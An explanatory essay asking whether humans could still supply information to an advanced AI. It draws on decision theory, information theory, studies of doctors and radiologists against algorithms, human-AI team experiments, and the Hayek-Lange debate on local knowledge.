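# Can humans tell an advanced AI anything it does not already know? The argument over redundancy and the case for preserving human knowledge

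## Why might human knowledge become redundant?

According to the redundancy argument, human contributions to knowledge become worthless once one AI system holds all of humanity's records and reasons and measures better than people do. The argument comes from the debate over superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. Some people in that debate hope that a superintelligence would still have a use for humans as a source of information. If the redundancy argument is sound, that hope is mistaken, and there is one less reason to keep languages, crafts and local memories alive. The argument concerns only the value of what people know, and people may matter for many other reasons.

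*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, bluntly argues that a superintelligence building a power plant or designing an experiment would only lose time by involving people. It points to chess, where a human paired with an AI plays better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone, and to medicine, where doctors who consult an AI often diagnose less well than the AI does by itself. *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, a journalist's essay published on Understanding AI in late 2023, takes the opposite view. It argues that knowledge limits AI more than computing power does, and that much economically important knowledge is in no public data set because it is held in the heads and private databases of millions of people and organisations.

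The essay nevertheless concedes that AI systems may one day surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks, and it does not claim that human minds have a "special sauce". The two sides can therefore agree about whether AI would reason better than people, but they disagree about where it would get its facts.

### The argument in four premises

Neither text sets the argument out step by step. An explicit version concerns an aggregate system, meaning an AI system that has absorbed the recorded knowledge of humanity and can combine it. It has four premises:

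1. The records premise: the system holds everything people have recorded.
2. The inference premise: from those records it can work out what people have left unrecorded.
3. The measurement premise: what it cannot work out, it can measure for itself more cheaply than by asking people.
4. The reasoning premise: given the same information, it reasons better than people do.

The conclusion is that people add nothing to what the system knows. A person can improve someone else's knowledge by supplying a fact or by drawing a better conclusion from facts already in hand. The reasoning premise rules out the better conclusion, and the other three premises together rule out the new fact. The measurement premise allows that people hold information the system lacks, as long as the system can get that information more efficiently another way.

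The records premise is an idealisation, since nobody has scanned every parish register and laboratory notebook, but this matters little because somebody could. A more serious difficulty is that the premises are universal claims, so one counterexample refutes them. If a woman remembers a remark her grandfather made and has never repeated it, she knows a fact that no archive contains and no instrument can go back and record. Her case defeats the argument logically, but it changes nobody's mind about the future. The dispute is worth having only about how valuable such information is, and for which decisions.

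### Three ways to lack a fact

Saying that the system "lacks" a piece of information can mean that the information is absent from its data, that nobody could derive it from those data, or that the system's own instruments could not obtain it. For example, someone draws a card from an ordinary pack of 52 and lays it face down. The system's records show that the card is a heart but do not show its rank, so the rank is absent from the data. If the records also list the twelve hearts still in the pack, the rank can be worked out by elimination. Without that list, the rank cannot be derived, but a camera could still read it if someone turned the card over. If the whole pack, including the drawn card, is then burned after only one person has seen the card's face, the system can learn the rank only by asking that person, unless it can read memories directly from a brain.

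Much of the case that humans can inform an advanced AI shows only that some facts are missing from its data. Today's systems have not read private databases, for example, but a firm could give them access. Human knowledge withstands the redundancy argument only if an AI could not get it any other way, as with the burnt card, or could do so only with difficulty.

The card is also a single fixed fact, whereas some human knowledge changes. What people know on a given date is a stock. Given enough time, an AI system could interview everyone alive and copy every archive, after which people would have nothing more to contribute from that stock. But people also produce a flow of new knowledge. They change their minds, coin slang, fall ill in new ways and make choices that nobody faced before, and a copy of today's stock does not contain next year's flow. Dekan rests the whole case on this flow in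 *AI Needs Us?*, arguing that a model of humanity is a map of a territory, and that the only way to learn what some complex processes will do is to let them run.

A flow of new human knowledge does not by itself defeat the redundancy argument, because the system might forecast that knowledge or observe it from a distance without asking anyone. But a flow, if valuable, gives a reason to preserve the people who produce it, while a stock of existing knowledge gives a reason to preserve the archive.

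### When a person's report is worth nothing

Decision theorists define the value of information as how much better a decision-maker can expect to do with it than without it. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply this to people and AI systems that judge the same cases. They take the best average payoff that anyone could reach by acting on the AI's and the person's judgements together, and subtract the best average payoff that anyone could reach by acting on the AI's judgement alone. The difference is the value of the complementary information, which is what the person's judgement reveals about the outcome beyond what the AI already uses.

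Both figures assume ideal use of the information, which somewhat weakens the evidence from chess and medicine. When a doctor with an AI does worse than the AI alone, the team's score does not show whether the doctor saw nothing that the AI missed or saw something and used it badly.

Guo and colleagues use the decision to carry an umbrella as a running example in their work. Getting caught in the rain is a loss of 100, carrying the umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 50, and the other outcomes involve no loss, so the umbrella is worth taking when the chance of rain exceeds one third. Suppose a forecasting system puts the chance at 30 per cent. The best policy is to leave the umbrella at home, with an average loss of 30. Now suppose a neighbour can see the hills. On half of the days with this forecast she reports dark cloud, and it rains on 50 per cent of those days; on the other half she reports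 clear sky, and it rains on 10 per cent. Taking the umbrella only when she reports cloud reduces the average loss to 17.5, so her reports are worth 12.5 a day. If her reports moved the chance only to 32 or 28 per cent, they would still provide some information about the rain but would not improve this decision, because both figures are below one third.

A person's report is worthless to the system for every decision if, given all the information the system already has, the report is statistically independent of the outcome. In that case, nothing the person could report changes any probability, so nothing changes the best action. If the report is not independent, at least one thing the person might report moves the probability of some event away from the system's figure, for example from 30 per cent to 50. On its own information, the system should decline a bet on that event that breaks even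 at 40 per cent, but it should accept the bet after hearing the report, so the report improves at least one decision.

This rule belongs to a theory that the statistician David Blackwell developed around 1950. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) treats any source of observations as an "experiment", which here can be an archive, a sensor or a witness. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person who has it can achieve any pattern of expected losses that the other makes possible. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever one can imitate the poorer experiment by adding random noise to the result of the richer one, which economists now call garbling. He could prove the converse only for two possible states of the world. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) credits Sherman and Stein with proving that the two ways of comparing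 experiments are equivalent when the number of outcomes is finite, and removes that restriction.

In *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, the economist Tilman Börgers (2023) defines a witness as redundant, given an archive, if a decision-maker who has the archive gains no new opportunities in any decision problem by having the witness too. Testimony can be redundant even if nobody could deduce it from the archive. Pure noise is an example, since no rainfall record reveals how a coin will land, yet the coin is useless for predicting rain. People could therefore surprise an advanced AI and still be redundant, unless what they told it could help with some decision.

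In the card example, the card is face down and the system knows it is a heart. If a person who glimpsed only the colour reports that it is red, each of the thirteen hearts still has a 1 in 13 chance of being the card. The colour is a garbling of the suit, so the report cannot improve any decision the system makes about the card, though it would have been useful to a system that did not know the suit. A person who saw the rank can help. If the prize for naming the card is 13, the system can expect to win 1 on its own, but it wins 13 every time if it is told the rank. Even learning whether the card is a court card (a jack, queen or king) doubles the expected prize from 1 to 2. None of these reports would help the system bet on the suit alone, because it already knows the suit.

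One source can be more informative than another in Blackwell's sense without making the other redundant. Suppose that a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90 per cent of the time and a person 70 per cent, that their errors are independent, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. The system is more informative, because reversing a quarter of its answers at random would produce a source exactly as reliable as the person. Yet when the two agree, they are right about 95 per cent of the time, and when they disagree, the system is right only about 79 per cent of the time. Someone who should act only when at least 85 per cent confident therefore does better by consulting both, acting when they agree and holding off when they disagree. The example depends on the errors being independent, and statistical tests are needed to show whether real experts' errors are close to independent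 of the system's.

### What reasoning can extract from a record

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) presents a very strong form of the inference premise, suggesting that a careful enough reasoner could learn a great deal from very little data. In the story, people study a transmission from space as it arrives one bit at a time, and they infer a remarkable amount from its regularities. The boldest passage, which the blogger titotal singled out for examination, describes a superintelligence with a webcam that has general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple.

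A theorem sets a limit to all such feats. It uses the idea of mutual information, which is the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces one's uncertainty about another. A card drawn from a full pack carries about 5.7 bits of uncertainty, and learning the suit removes 2 of them. Now let X be some fact about the world, D a record that bears on it, and Z anything at all that one computes from D without further access to X. The data-processing inequality is

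I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D),

where I stands for mutual information. Reasoning about a record cannot yield more information about the world than the record holds. A system that knows only that the card is a heart can run for a thousand years and will still be short of the remaining 3.7 bits. Random guessing inside the computation does not help either, because the guesses have no connection with the card.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) proves in a few lines that Z reveals at most as much about X as D does. Z comes from D alone, so it adds nothing once D is known, and the two together reveal only what D reveals. This total also equals what Z reveals plus whatever D adds to Z. The amount D adds cannot be negative, so what Z reveals cannot exceed the total.

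Yudkowsky's webcam example is consistent with this limit, because he claims only that the AI would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis, perhaps not the leading one. An AI could think of the theory by computation, but to prefer it to Newton's on the evidence, it would need observations on which the two theories differ. Their predictions for a falling apple differ by far less than a webcam can register.

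Several researchers argue that the inequality, though true, is a poor guide to learning. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an opponent's encrypted messages. By the standard measure, the encrypted text contains as much information about the opponent's plans as the plain text, since a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Actual readers lack that power, so decryption gives them information they could not use before. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the same point with the examples of mathematics, in which people derive new results from axioms without outside information, and AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from the rules of the game without using any human games. They propose a way to measure how much structure an observer with limited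 computing power can learn from data, and show that computation can increase that amount.

These objections help the redundancy argument because they mean that a system with enough computing power could go far beyond what its records state outright, wherever the records already determine the answer. The essay in Understanding AI underestimates this. It compares AI systems to a physics student who has reached the frontier of her subject after 20 textbooks and gains almost nothing from another 180, and it predicts that their performance on many tasks will level off near the human frontier for the same reason. The comparison works poorly for theorems and for connections between results that no single reader had put side by side, though it is fair for facts that nobody has yet observed.

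A narrower set of facts cannot be inferred at all. If two different pasts would have left exactly the same archive, no analysis of the archive can show which of them happened. Many other facts left faint traces and fall between that extreme and the theorem, so the inference premise holds for them to varying degrees. The number of fish a village caught in a certain year may be partly recoverable from tax rolls and weather records, but what the fishermen said to each other on the quay probably is not.

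The same inequality applies to people. A historian who has read only what the system has read, and has made no other relevant observations, cannot add information that the record lacks. The historian can still save the system some work by doing a calculation it has not done, but under the reasoning premise that saving is small. On these grounds, human observation is harder to replace than human scholarship.

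None of this affects the measurement premise. Li and colleagues also show that when a new signal enters from outside, the ceiling on what the system can learn rises only by the information the signal carries about the world beyond what the record already holds. That amount is zero exactly when the signal would be worthless by Blackwell's theory. A person's report can be such a signal, but so can a thermometer reading or the result of a test run. The inequality therefore shows that a system needs contact with the world to learn more about it, but not that the contact has to go through people.

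The two sides have also argued about whether other routes are easier in practice. An essay in Understanding AI recalls that Edison tried 1,600 materials for the filament of the light bulb, and argues that such trial and error is slow and usually needs the help of many people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom the essay's author interviewed, replied that a more intelligent designer could look for structures that are robust to whatever it does not know, as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them afterwards. Such a designer would have less need for the missing information because it would choose plans whose success does not depend on it. This is an option wherever there are many ways to reach a goal, but much less of one when the goal itself concerns the missing fact, such as what a certain patient is allergic to.

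### What each kind of human information would have to defeat

Local knowledge consists of facts about a particular time, place or person that people on the spot know but no central record holds. It counts against the redundancy argument only if an AI cannot infer it from related records and asking people costs less than installing a sensor. Tacit knowledge is missing from written records because people can use it but cannot fully put it into words. An AI might still infer it from film of skilled people at work, or acquire it by practising with a body of its own. Tacit knowledge therefore counts against the argument only if each of these methods fails or costs more than learning from the people who have it.

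Living things and human societies belong to the flow of new information. They stay informative if the only way to find out what they will do next is to let it happen, a possibility that challenges the inference premise. People's existence would then be useful to an AI, but what they say would be useful only if the AI could not learn as much by silently observing them.

The argument that human preferences will become redundant depends mostly on the measurement premise. A system could watch what people choose and perhaps scan their brains, but it is unclear whether this would work as well as asking them, or whether people always have an answer to find before they have thought about the question. For fresh human writing and speech used to train later systems, the argument depends instead on the inference premise. This material matters if systems that learn from their own output get worse without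 it, and if experiments and automatic checks cannot replace it.

The value of a human point of view depends on the reasoning premise, which is ambiguous. A system that reasons better on average may still go wrong in cases that a person gets right, so the person's judgement can be worth having even when both have the same information. The risk is greatest where several AI judges have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a superintelligence that wanted varied advice could design a range of AI minds far more diverse than human beings and cheaper to run. Human judgement would then have to differ usefully from that of every other judge the system could build for the same money.

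## How can one tell whether people add anything to a better predictor?

People can predict less accurately than a machine and still have information it lacks, because accuracy also depends on how well they use what they know. Since the 1950s, researchers have repeatedly found that simple statistical formulas often predict better than trained professionals. Those professionals may still know something relevant that the formula leaves out, but predict less accurately because they misjudge the rest of the evidence.

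Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, illustrate this with a simple model in which an outcome Y is the sum of two factors and some noise:

Y = X + U + noise.

An algorithm predicts Y as well as possible from X alone. An expert observes both X and U but considers only whether each is positive or negative, and her predictions also contain some random error.

Suppose X is equally likely to be −5, −1, 1 or 5, U is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and there is no noise. The algorithm predicts X and is always off by 1. The expert counts each factor as +1 or −1 and adds the two, so she is right when X is −1 or 1 and off by 4 when X is −5 or 5. Her mean squared error is 8, against 1 for the algorithm. Doubling all her predictions, which is the best linear correction, reduces her error only to 6. Yet anyone who has both X and her prediction can predict Y perfectly. If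 X is 5 and she predicts 2, then U must be 1 and Y must be 6.

A second expert who ignores U and reports only the sign of X has a mean squared error of 9 and adds nothing to the algorithm. Both experts are much less accurate than the algorithm, and their scores do not show that only one of them adds anything to it.

### Swapping decisions between matched cases

To tell such experts apart, Alur and colleagues hold the algorithm's inputs fixed. If two cases have the same X and an expert judges them differently, X cannot explain the difference. She either noticed something else or decided on a whim. If it was a whim, her judgement is statistically independent of the outcome given X, and that is the condition under which, in Blackwell's theory, a report is worthless for every decision. Their procedure, called ExpertTest, checks this condition in four steps:

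1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
2. Add up the expert's errors over all the pairs.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two judgements, so that each case gets the judgement she made about the other. Then add up the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and count how often the shuffled judgements do at least as well as the real ones.

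If the expert used nothing beyond X, her real judgements are like one more shuffle and are equally likely to rank anywhere among the others. If almost none of a thousand shuffles does as well, she very probably used something beyond X. Nobody has to model how the expert thinks or choose an algorithm to compare her with. A positive result holds for every algorithm restricted to the same inputs, however sophisticated.

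Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors have to decide which of these patients to admit. A standard aid is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which is based on nine characteristics, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and liver disease. The researchers classed a case as serious if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to hospital within 30 days. About 42 per cent of cases were serious. When the researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the case was serious, the doctors were right 55 per cent of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 would have been right 79 per cent of the time.

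Much of this gap reflects the doctors' caution. They admitted 86 per cent of patients and caught 99 per cent of the serious cases, whereas the rule would have caught only 73 per cent. A more cautious rule, admitting everyone with a score above 1, would have caught 98 per cent and been right 60 per cent of the time. With similar caution, then, using the score works at least about as well as the doctors' judgment, though not much better.

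The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine inputs. Most pairs were uninformative because the doctors made the same decision about both patients or both had the same outcome. In the other 44 pairs, only one patient was a serious case and the doctors admitted only one of the two. They admitted the serious case in 42 of these pairs and the other patient in 2. Someone tossing a coin would do as well as the doctors less than once in ten billion attempts.

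So the doctors were using information that is not among the nine inputs. One possibility is whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse. That may not be in the hospital's records either, but a doctor can ask.

Admission may itself turn a borderline case into one that counts as serious, because a patient in hospital can receive urgent treatment that a patient at home cannot. Alur and colleagues argue that this is much less of a problem than it might be, because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the treatment, and because they also counted patients who went home and came back.

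A larger limitation is that the score used only nine inputs, whereas the redundancy argument is about a system with vastly more. An AI with the patient's full record would know about many prescriptions, and one that listened to the consultation would hear the answer about blood thinners. The study shows that doctors knew something the score lacked, but not that an AI could learn it only from them.

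### Testing people against a system with many inputs

Matching becomes harder as the number of inputs grows. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the same patients by the nine inputs and got 669 groups, most containing only a handful of people. With full medical records, every patient would be unique, leaving no identical pairs to swap. The strict version of the test is therefore least practical for the kind of system the redundancy argument is about.

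One solution is to match cases by the system's prediction instead of its inputs. Suppose an AI gives a hundred patients the same 30 per cent risk of a serious outcome. If doctors' decisions distinguish the patients who get worse from those who recover, the doctors could improve the forecast. In the bleeding data, the doctors' decisions remained informative at most levels of the score. The same check would work for an AI with any number of inputs. It would also work for people who forecast elections or prices, since their predictions can eventually be compared with what happened.

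Matching on predictions makes the test easier to run but a positive result harder to interpret. A person can pass without knowing anything the AI was not told, by making better use of the same material. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), for example, compared three radiologists with eight leading image classifiers at spotting a partial or complete lung collapse on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the classifiers. But all eight classifiers reported a collapse on 148 of the X-rays, and on these the radiologists' opinions still carried information about whether there was one.

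The published rates correspond to 106 patients with a collapsed lung and 42 without, so the chance of a collapse in this group was 72 per cent. It fell to 49 per cent when the first radiologist called the X-ray clear, and rose to 79 per cent when that radiologist reported a collapse. Those shifts could matter to a doctor weighing a risky treatment, but the radiologists were not right much more often than the classifiers. The classifiers were right about 106 of the 148 patients, and the three radiologists about 107, 97 and 107. Alur, Raghavan and Shah rate the radiologists higher on this group because they use a correlation measure that gives zero to anyone who answers every case the same way, as the classifiers did here.

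The radiologists had only the X-ray, so whatever they added came from reading it differently. A better classifier might learn to read it the same way. The result therefore bears on the reasoning premise but doesn't show whether people had facts that the machine lacked. The standard of truth is also open to question, because it was the majority vote of five other radiologists. Any mistake that the whole profession tends to make would count as expertise.

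### Measuring how much people add

ExpertTest shows whether people add information, but not how much that information could improve decisions. Guo and colleagues propose a measure of this improvement that assumes ideal use of the information. Since nobody can observe ideal use, they estimate it by training one statistical model to predict the outcome from the AI's prediction alone and another to predict it from the AI's prediction and the human judgement together. For each case, they choose the best action according to each model's predictions, and then they compare the average payoffs. A weak model may miss a useful signal, and one that fits the data too closely may find a signal where there is none, so the researchers recommend checking the models on cases they were not trained on.

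One application compared radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays with the predictions of five image models. The outcome came from two blood tests that indicate heart trouble, so the radiologists were not graded by other radiologists' opinions. For all five models, the reports and the predictions each contained information the other lacked. This is firmer evidence that the radiologists contributed something, but it does not show whether they had extra facts about the patients or read the images differently.

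Their second application concerned deepfakes, videos manipulated with neural networks. More than 5,500 people had judged whether videos were genuine, first on their own and then with the prediction of an AI that was about 65 per cent accurate. Guo and colleagues defined the maximum as the value of everything in the data: the AI's predictions, the human judgements and seven features of each video, such as blurriness. The AI's predictions captured about 65 per cent of that maximum, people's unaided judgements about 15 per cent, and their judgements after seeing the AI's prediction about 30 per cent.

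Some or all of the 15 per cent may overlap with what the AI already captures, so it does not measure how much people would add to the AI. The 30 per cent is more discouraging for human-AI teams, because people saw a prediction worth 65 per cent by itself and their final answers lacked more than half of that value. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, traces part of the loss to flickering faces. The AI made good use of this sign, but people mostly missed it, even after they had seen the AI's prediction.

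### How much weight a less accurate judge deserves

When judgements are numerical estimates, a standard formula gives the best way to combine them. Suppose that neither the AI nor the person tends to guess too high or too low. Let a be the standard deviation of the AI's errors, h the standard deviation of the person's errors and ρ the correlation between the two. A combined estimate gives weight w to the person and 1 − w to the AI. The variance of its error is smallest when

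w = (a² − ρah) / (a² + h² − 2ρah),

and that smallest variance is

a²h²(1 − ρ²) / (a² + h² − 2ρah).

In a hypothetical case, the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and therefore a variance of 1, while the person's errors have a standard deviation of 2.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on the person | Error variance of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.91 |
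| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.80 |

Someone whose errors are typically twice as large as the AI's can thus reduce the variance by a fifth if the errors are unrelated, and by about 9 per cent if they are slightly related. At a correlation of 0.5 the person is no help, because her error equals the AI's error plus unrelated noise. Above 0.5 she becomes useful again, because her errors exaggerate the AI's. The gap between the two estimates then shows which way the AI has probably gone wrong, and the best combination moves the AI's estimate away from hers. In practice that would be risky unless one knew the correlation very precisely.

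By the same formula, a person adds less as the AI improves. If the AI's errors shrink to a standard deviation of 0.1 while the person's stay at 2, even a person whose errors are independent of the AI's gets a weight of only 0.0025, and consulting her reduces the variance by a quarter of one per cent. If their errors have a correlation of just 0.05, consulting her does not reduce the variance at all. For routine estimates, this supports the redundancy argument in practice, because a contribution that small will rarely be worth the effort of asking.

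A single weight for human judgment averages over all cases. A doctor whose risk estimates are usually poor may occasionally learn a decisive fact, such as that the patient has been taking someone else's blood thinners. Her judgment deserves nearly all the weight in that case, even though it deserves almost none in most others. An AI that consulted people would do better to learn when they are likely to know something than to give every opinion the same small weight.

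### Why teams waste what people know

These calculations assume that someone combines the judgements well. In most experiments the person does this, after seeing the AI's advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The teams beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where it was better.

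In one set of experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' data, people who had to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. When the task was to identify birds in photographs, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time and the team 90 per cent. The bird result shows that a weaker judge, in this case the AI, can help a stronger one a great deal. With the hotel reviews, people were the weaker judges but made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI.

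People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined. The redundancy argument concerns the reverse case, in which the system decides and may ask people for information. Poor results from systems where people decide therefore do not show that an AI making the decision would gain nothing by asking them.

The pattern has persisted with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find, read and code 420 more recent papers. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results because most experiments did not test the AI by itself. The researchers also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Teams tended to do better when the person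 and the AI handled different parts of a task, though the researchers treat this as a lead for further experiments.

A better display can recover some of the lost information. Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate house prices before and after seeing the predictions of one of two AI models. One model used two facts about each house that people saw only in a form they could not interpret. Among people assigned to that model, seeing its predictions reduced the average error by about 6 percentage points. The reduction was 6.9 points when the screen also highlighted where the AI had information that people were not using, compared with 5.9 points for a conventional explanation.

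Chess is an earlier example of human partners becoming less useful as machines improved. In 2005 two amateurs using several chess programs won an online tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Some of their rivals were grandmasters who also used programs. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited the amateurs' skill in working with the machines. Engines have since become so strong that a human partner generally makes them play worse. But both partners can see the whole position, so a person can contribute only better reasoning. The decline of these teams therefore supports the reasoning premise but is little evidence about whether people hold facts that machines lack.

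Much of the medical evidence has the same limitation, because the doctor and the model read the same written case. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians diagnosed such cases with or without GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, although *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that this comparison was exploratory.

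Newer models have done even better. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors could improve the answers of OpenAI's September 2024 models by editing them, but that by April 2025 GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring doctors without that help. OpenAI designed the test and GPT-4.1 graded it, though its grades agreed with doctors' grades about as well as doctors agreed with one another. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with four general-purpose models on 150 primary-care cases. The physicians' leading diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis 57 per cent of the time, compared with 67 to 79 per cent for the models working alone.

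In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The published counts imply that the assistant alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent, so the physicians would have been right more often if they had always copied its answer.

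The physicians still had something to add, because in 48 of the decisions their first answer was right and the assistant's was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 94 per cent of the time. But it was hard to tell which 48 decisions these were. Physicians usually kept their correct answer when they thought that none of the assistant's sources supported its wrong one, but they abandoned it in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support the assistant. Trusting the physician whenever the sources looked weak would not have helped, because among those decisions the assistant alone was right 50 times and the physician alone 25 times.

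In some studies, people working with an AI have outperformed the AI alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with GPT-4o named the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time and outperformed the model alone, although each student saw only three cases. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* provides stronger evidence, from more than 2,000 written cases. Combined diagnoses from physicians and language models were more accurate than those of individual physicians, single models, physician-only groups or model-only groups. The physicians evidently got some cases right that the models got wrong, but newer models may make fewer of those mistakes.

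In a written case, somebody has already examined the patient, asked the questions and decided which answers to include. Studies of written cases can show whether doctors still reason usefully alongside an AI, but they leave out the stage when a doctor might discover something new. The doctors in the bleeding study had the patients in front of them, so they could find out things that nobody had yet written down.

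## What do people know that no one has recorded?

A patient's answer to a doctor's question is easy to write down, but until someone does, no archive contains it. Much of what people know is like this. A farmer knows which corner of a field floods, a buyer for a factory suspects that a supplier is about to go bankrupt, a laboratory keeps a drawer of unpublished failed experiments, and an old woman remembers which leaves her village used for fevers. All of them could state what they know, whereas a violin maker might struggle to explain the craft. Their knowledge is missing from the record because nobody had a reason to write it down or somebody had a reason not to. As long as it is missing, the records premise is false, and the dispute is about how easily an aggregate system could make it true.

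### Hayek against the planners

The best-known argument against gathering such knowledge in one place comes from economics. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues against central planning, in which one authority directs a whole economy. Hayek granted that a well-chosen body of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But he argued that an economy also depends on local knowledge, and that practically everyone has some that nobody else has. His examples include a shipper who makes a living by using the spare space on half-empty cargo steamers, an estate agent who knows about temporary opportunities, and anyone who knows of a machine that is not fully used.

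A central planner receives information as statistics, and compiling statistics means grouping together things that differ in place or quality. Hayek pointed out that a particular decision may depend on those differences. Local knowledge also goes out of date quickly. He argued that economic problems arise only because circumstances change, and that goods keep flowing because people adjust every day, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. He thought that others could use what a person knows only by leaving the decision to that person or securing his active cooperation.

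Hayek's alternative was the price system. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and users everywhere economise, though few of them know why. This supports the redundancy argument, because an AI that could see every price would learn that tin was scarce without talking to a miner. But a price is a coarse summary of what buyers and sellers know, a garbling in Blackwell's sense. The AI could not tell from the price whether a flood had closed a mine for a month or a new industry had started buying tin, and anyone deciding whether to dig a new mine needs to know which.

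### Lange's computer

The Polish economist Oskar Lange had been on the other side of this debate since the 1930s. Critics of planning had said that nobody could solve the thousands of simultaneous equations that describe an economy in balance. Lange answered that planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he wrote that his answer would now be much simpler, because planners could put the equations on a computer and have the solution in less than a second. He called the market itself a "computing device of the preelectronic age". He conceded that some economic processes were too complex for any computer, and that a computer's forecasts would still have to be checked against the market.

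This deals with the arithmetic, but the equations need numbers, such as how much tin each factory could use and what each household would buy at each price. Lange did not discuss how planners would get them. In effect he was defending the reasoning premise, while Hayek objected mainly to the records premise. The enormous growth in computing power since 1967 therefore strengthens Lange's argument considerably but does not answer Hayek's main objection.

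Lange himself observed that investment changes the facts on which it is based, because a television industry creates the demand for television sets. He took this as a reason to plan long-term investment instead of leaving it to the market, but it also makes planning harder, because a planner cannot collect figures on demand that does not exist yet.

### Can AI collect what planners could not?

Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI makes much local knowledge recordable and therefore easy to move. It turns paper archives into searchable data, picks up experts' rules of thumb from transcripts and recordings of their work, and finds patterns that no person could list. A shopkeeper once knew more than a distant executive about surplus stock or a customer's favourite ice cream, but they suggest that a retailer's central computers may now hold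 more of this information than the shopkeeper does.

Some of their examples are decades old. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 its system was generating restocking orders for each store. Both companies got much of the information they needed from sales data, so neither had to persuade shop managers to write down everything they knew.

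Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also model who should control a business as knowledge becomes easier to copy. One of their illustrations is a café chain with a headquarters and local managers, each of whom can put effort into learning a neighbourhood's tastes. If only the manager can hold that knowledge, she should own the café, because she will work harder at learning when she could profit from it without headquarters. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, central ownership is certain to be more efficient in their model if

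λ > 1 + 3α.

Here λ is the factor by which coordination from headquarters multiplies the return on her extra effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated return she could get on her own. Any gain from coordination would be enough if she could get nothing alone, but coordination would have to multiply the return by more than 2.5 if she could get half the uncoordinated return alone. Central ownership may still be better when the inequality fails, if headquarters' own efforts are valuable enough.

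The inequality also marks the point above which the manager has more reason to learn under central ownership than she would as an owner. Below it she has less, so headquarters can copy everything she knows today and still lose what she would have found out next year. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises work by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar that describes a similar danger for society. People who learn about their own circumstances also add to the general knowledge that everyone uses. If AI agents give them less reason to learn, that general knowledge may shrink and, in the worst case, gradually disappear for the most part.

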